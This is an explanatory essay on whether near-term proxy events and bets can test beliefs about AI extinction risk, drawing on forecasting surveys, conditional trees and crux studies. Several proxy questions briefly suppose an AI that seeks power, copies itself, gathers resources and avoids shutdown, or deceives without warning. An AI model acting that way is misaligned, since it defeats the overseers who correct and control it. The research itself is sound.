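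It can be unclear whether even a recent, public event settles a question. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Someone who had bet on an early restriction would not have won, despite being roughly right about the politics.

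A company can also drop the measure that people are forecasting. In a survey about 2025, forecasters gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people's opinions. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI dropped that category in April, so the forecasts couldn't be scored.

### A bet that both sides accept

Suppose a pessimist puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% and a sceptic puts it at 0.5%. If a certain alarming event happened by 2030, the pessimist would move to 20% and the sceptic to 1%. If it didn't happen, the pessimist would move to 5% and the sceptic to 0.4%.

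These numbers fix how likely each of them must think the event is. Someone who expects future evidence to raise their estimate on average should have raised it already. The two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, therefore have to average out to the current one. If *c* is the pessimist's probability for the event, then

20*c* + 5(1 − *c*) = 10

and *c* is 33%. The same sum for the sceptic gives 17%.

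They can therefore bet at a break-even probability of 25%. If the pessimist stakes $25 against the sceptic's $75, each expects to gain about $8.

| | Pessimist | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 points |
| The event happens | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| The event doesn't happen | 5% | 0.4% | 4.6 points |

If the event happens, the pessimist collects $75 and both people double their estimates of the risk of extinction. The pessimist's estimate is still twenty times the sceptic's, and the gap in percentage points has doubled. The bet has settled the proxy question without reducing their disagreement about extinction.

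The pessimist and the sceptic disagree because they started with different probabilities of extinction, not because either is being stubborn. They nearly agree on how strong the evidence is, since each thinks the event is about twice as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't (67% and 30% for the pessimist, 33% and 17% for the sceptic). To raise the sceptic's probability from 0.5% to 10%, an event would have to be about 22 times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't.

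There is also a limit to how much an event can raise anyone's estimate of extinction risk, because the chance that the event happens *and* humanity dies out can't exceed the chance that humanity dies out. A sceptic who gives extinction a 0.5% chance and the event 17% can therefore move to 3% at most (0.5% divided by 0.17). To reach 10%, the sceptic would have to start by giving the event no more than a 5% chance. So only an event the sceptic doesn't expect could win the sceptic over, and an event that both sides expect can't raise either side's estimate by much.

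### Questions built from interviews

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for events that would change people's estimates the most. They interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI safety or governance, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. The interviewees first gave a probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They then named a plausible event by about 2030 that would alarm them, a further event by about 2050, and another by about 2070. At each step they estimated how much their probability of extinction would change. The result is a *conditional tree*, a branching diagram that shows the events and how each would change the final probability.

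A team of writers turned these ideas into 75 questions with exact terms. One is whether AI systems will take away people's ordinary freedoms by 2030. The answer is "yes" if, for example, AI systems in some country keep at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election, or restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months.

After a quick first round, McCaslin and colleagues cut the list to about a dozen questions. Eight superforecasters, who put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, then spent around 20 minutes on each question. Eleven experts, whose average estimate was 16.8%, each answered a few.

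The researchers measured how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction the answer would remove, on average. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, which for a probability *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

Entropy is zero when a person is certain and highest at 50%. If someone gives the event a probability of *c*, and would move from *p* to *p*₁ if it happened or *p*₀ if it didn't, the question's score is

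1 − [*c* *H*(*p*₁) + (1 − *c*) *H*(*p*₀)] / *H*(*p*)

A truthful oracle who revealed whether humanity would die out would score 100%. The event in the two-person example scores 8% for the pessimist and 1.3% for the sceptic.

| Event | Superforecasters' average score | Experts' average score |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
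| AI systems stop many people from voting, moving or using their money, by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers have to shut down a costly AI that seeks power, by 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts judge that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be cheap to make, by 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay little attention, by 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
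| No AI is both highly capable and demonstrably aligned, by 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

For comparison, superforecasters gave an average score of 0.3% to one of the most popular AI questions on forecasting sites, whether a computer will pass a particular version of the Turing test by 2030. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative to superforecasters as the popular questions (*p* = 0.025).

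The ranking of the individual questions is much less certain. The question about the loss of freedoms scored high because of one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their risk estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Of the other seven, three wouldn't have changed their estimates at all and one would have become less worried. One person's strong opinion also determined the rank of the question about a million deaths. Only four to six experts answered each question, and no two questions' scores differed significantly in either group.

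Among the experts, the average score did rise with later due dates, from 0.6% for questions due by 2030 to 5.9% for later ones (*p* = 0.043). A proxy that is highly informative to pessimists may therefore take decades to resolve, and a bet on it would be discounted in the same way as a contract on survival. The best of these late questions also depend on polls of experts, so bettors would need to trust experts who haven't yet been born or trained.

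The same event can move the two sides' estimates in opposite directions. If nobody had built a capable and aligned AI by 2070, the experts' estimates would rise by half on average, while the superforecasters' would fall by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of an aligned system as a sign that nobody had built a very capable one.

Seven of the superforecasters also considered four of the most alarming events together. If all four happened, their average estimate would rise from 0.94% to about 10%, still below the experts' initial estimate. Two of the seven had already roughly quadrupled their estimates since the main survey in July 2023, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%, although none of the four events had happened. They may have reacted to other news or to the exercise of thinking through the scenarios, but their estimates changed more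 than they would have in response to most of the proxies.

If a check shows that someone's estimates don't fit together, the cause is more likely to be a mistake than insincerity. The pessimist in the example would be inconsistent if they gave the event a 60% chance, for instance, because the conditional estimates would then imply an overall risk of 14% instead of 10%. The superforecasters in this study often broke the ceiling rule at first, and the survey software had to prompt them to revise.

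### Where pessimists and sceptics part ways

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 pessimists and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023 and asked them to work out why they disagreed. The participants estimated the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the pessimists 31.

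The pessimists' median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six pessimists who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than because of anything the sceptics had told them.

Participants also proposed *cruxes*, near-term questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously. Pessimists would become somewhat less worried if several more years passed without one. But for the median pair of one pessimist and one sceptic, learning the answer would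 on average narrow the gap between them only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

That is a reduction of about 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that if one foreseeable answer could be relied on to close most of the gap, the two sides would already disagree less, which is a better explanation for the small reduction than closed-mindedness. They had still hoped to find stronger cruxes, and invited readers to propose some.

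Several popular topics were weak cruxes, including the near-term economic effects of AI and progress in many of its abilities. The large bets on economic growth are therefore unlikely to settle the argument about extinction. The pessimists' best questions mostly concerned alignment, whereas the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power, so the answer to one side's ideal proxy question would often not change the other side's view.

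The two groups agreed on more than their headline estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, such as AI halving the population or making most people miserable, the median estimates were 40% for pessimists and 30% for sceptics. But the groups differed on timing. The median pessimist expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450, and a sceptic with that timetable would learn little from any event before 2030.

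Some of the sceptics also disliked that label. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." A public argument in which one side says 20% and the other 0.12% can hide that both are worried.

Each group also expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest that important new evidence had appeared. But people who wanted to keep agreeing with their friends would expect the same thing. This kind of proxy is awkward for a test of sincerity, because someone waiting for permission to change their public estimate would find it as informative as someone looking for evidence.

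### Which side forecast AI progress better

If short-run questions are a good guide to long-run judgement, we can check whose short-run forecasts came true. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the probabilities participants had assigned to the results AI later achieved on three standard tests and at the Mathematical Olympiad.

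| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. All four results largely reflect one fact, that language models improved faster than people expected, so they are far from independent. Multiplying their ratios together as if they were independent would favour the experts by 65 to one, which is far too much. A single question favours the experts by between two and four to one, which is closer to what the evidence supports.

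Across all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared, and the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Climate experts, for example, expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

The more accurate individuals also didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-run risks, so neither pessimists nor sceptics can dismiss the other side as worse forecasters. But the test may not have been sensitive enough to find a connection. Individual participants did worse than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. Such questions can't separate good judgement from caution very well.

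A second check had a similar result among people who were mostly worried. The AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI, asked 421 people to forecast AI's progress in 2025. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better than humans would lead to something like extinction. According to Epoch AI, their median forecasts of test scores were mostly close. They expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model scored 40.7%. They were less accurate about effects in the wider world. They expected annualised revenue at three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Those who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected this later.

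Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI's progress every year. Alexander cites, for example, a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the seven famous Millennium Problems in mathematics that year.

Superforecasters seem to have changed their minds about AI's power. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating rose by 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts. If human-level AI comes this century, the median superforecaster now expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk have not necessarily risen to match.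 The sceptics and pessimists in Rosenberg and colleagues' study already agreed that very capable AI was coming this century, yet their estimates of the danger differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

### Smaller disasters and faster progress

In its survey of May and June 2026, the institute asked for the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the general public.

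This question has several features of a good proxy. The winner of a bet could collect, the event is directly about harm, and both groups of forecasters thought that if it happened at all, there was an even chance of its happening by 2035. But superforecasters, who had been the sceptics about extinction in 2022, thought this event *more* likely than experts did, so in a bet between the two medians, the superforecaster would be betting that the disaster would happen.

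The event is also so likely that learning it will happen would change few minds. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 2%. Such a catastrophe would also count as a harm event, so someone who held both median views and learned only that a harm event would happen by 2050 should raise their estimate from 2% to 3.2% (2% divided by 0.62).

The panel's estimates depend much more on how fast AI advances. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best of them. The unconditional figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

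| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | If progress is slow | Without a condition | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The speed of progress by 2030 could therefore be a good proxy. If we leave out the panel's third, moderate scenario, learning which of the other two came true would remove about 8% of the uncertainty of a person who held the views in the bottom row. That is more than twice the highest average score for any question due by 2030 in McCaslin and colleagues' study. But people will argue about which scenario came true, which is why the institute had earlier asked panellists to predict one another's votes.

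Alexander warns against reading such conditional forecasts as causal claims. Voters may elect the opposition because the economy is already bad, so a forecast of a weak economy "if the opposition wins" doesn't show that the opposition would harm it. Similarly, rapid AI progress might coincide with weak regulation or an arms race, which would account for some of the extra risk. This matters if the table is used to argue for slowing AI down, but less if it is used to choose a proxy, since a proxy can indicate danger without causing it.

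The institute now also collects forecasts from AI models, which have no careers to protect, though the companies that train them have an interest in the answer. In September 2026 the median forecast of four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, three times the experts' figure, with individual models ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. As a short-term proxy, the models forecast the top score on an index of AI capabilities for March 2027, then estimated the risk of catastrophe if that score reached the 75th percentile of their forecasts. Under that condition, their estimate of the risk by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take the median from 0.47% to about 0.67%. Bettors would learn the score soon, but it probably wouldn't change their minds much.

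### From fifty deaths to everyone

If small AI disasters become common, researchers could count them and try to extrapolate to large ones. The simplest method is to assume that each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster rarer by some constant factor. The table applies three such factors to a disaster that has killed at least 50 people.

| Each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster | Chance that it kills at least 800 million | Chance that it kills all 8 billion |
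|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times rarer | 1 in 28 | 1 in 44 |
| 3.2 times rarer | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 12,600 |
| 10 times rarer | 1 in 16 million | 1 in 160 million |

A pessimist and a sceptic could agree on every small disaster so far and still choose different rows. A record of a few dozen accidents, nearly all with fewer than a thousand deaths, would help estimate the factor for small disasters, but it couldn't show that the same factor applies over the next six or seven tenfold steps. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that AI has no equivalent of the physics of asteroids applies here.

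The median expert's figures of 62% and 2% imply that about one harm event in 31 would be a catastrophe, close to the top row. But the experts probably didn't reach these figures by extrapolating along a curve. Panellists most often mentioned cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as harm events, and a power cut caused by a software error is a different kind of event from an AI system trying to kill people. Pessimists who fear an AI system of that kind could see a hundred power cuts without learning much about the risk. Extinction also requires something to keep killing until the last scattered survivors are dead, and a main disagreement in Rosenberg and colleagues' study was whether that would stay difficult even for a very advanced AI.

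A small disaster could also make a large one less likely. Some of the panel's forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, while others doubted it. That is presumably why the question about a million deaths in McCaslin and colleagues' study also required a panel of experts to judge that the world's response hadn't noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. This requirement makes a "yes" much more alarming but also less likely. Superforecasters gave it a 6% chance, so a bet on the question would probably show only that an unlikely event hadn't happened.

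Estimates for different sizes of disaster are easy to confuse in public debate. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, where a million deaths could count as a catastrophe, experts put most of the risks they considered above 10% by 2030. The institute's median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people. The two panels had different members, but the definition of catastrophe probably explains most of the gap between their estimates.

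### Accepting the result and denying the link

Someone who loses a bet on a proxy can pay up and agree that the event happened, but still say, often with good reason, that it has no bearing on extinction. Epoch AI describes a disagreement between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects the most powerful AI to arrive decades later than Lifland does. They differ crucially over how much test scores reveal about progress towards such AI. A rapid rise in scores would not prove Erdil wrong, because he never claimed that they would rise slowly.

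The reply is more suspicious when someone thinks of it only after losing. Researchers can guard against that by recording both conditional estimates in advance, as Christiano did before the Mathematical Olympiad. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking their participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether their estimates change as they said they would. A sceptic who had said they would go from 0.5% to 1% but stayed at 0.5% would then need to explain why.

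People can avoid being tested by a proxy question if they say beforehand that its answer would barely change their estimate. For every question in McCaslin and colleagues' main survey, at least one person in each group would have learned little or nothing from the answer. Someone who believes the danger is centuries away can honestly expect to learn little, and so can a pessimist who expects a deceptive AI to give no warning. But a proxy question cannot test an estimate that no event in the next ten years would change.

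A bet on a proxy also rewards honesty only about the proxy. Two people might both sincerely give the event a 33% chance, while one believes that the risk of extinction is 10% and the other privately believes it is 2% but says 10% to please colleagues. They would accept and refuse the same bets on the event. The second person could also repeat the first's conditional estimates of 20% if the event happens and 5% if it doesn't, which are consistent with the false 10%.

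Betting on many proxies at once would make it more expensive to claim a 10% risk while privately believing 2%, if people who hold those two beliefs expect different things in the near future. Someone making the false claim would have to bet on forecasts they didn't believe or reveal their real view. But in the 2022 tournament, the most and least worried participants made much the same short-run forecasts about AI, so that person would have had very little to lose by betting as the most worried participants did.
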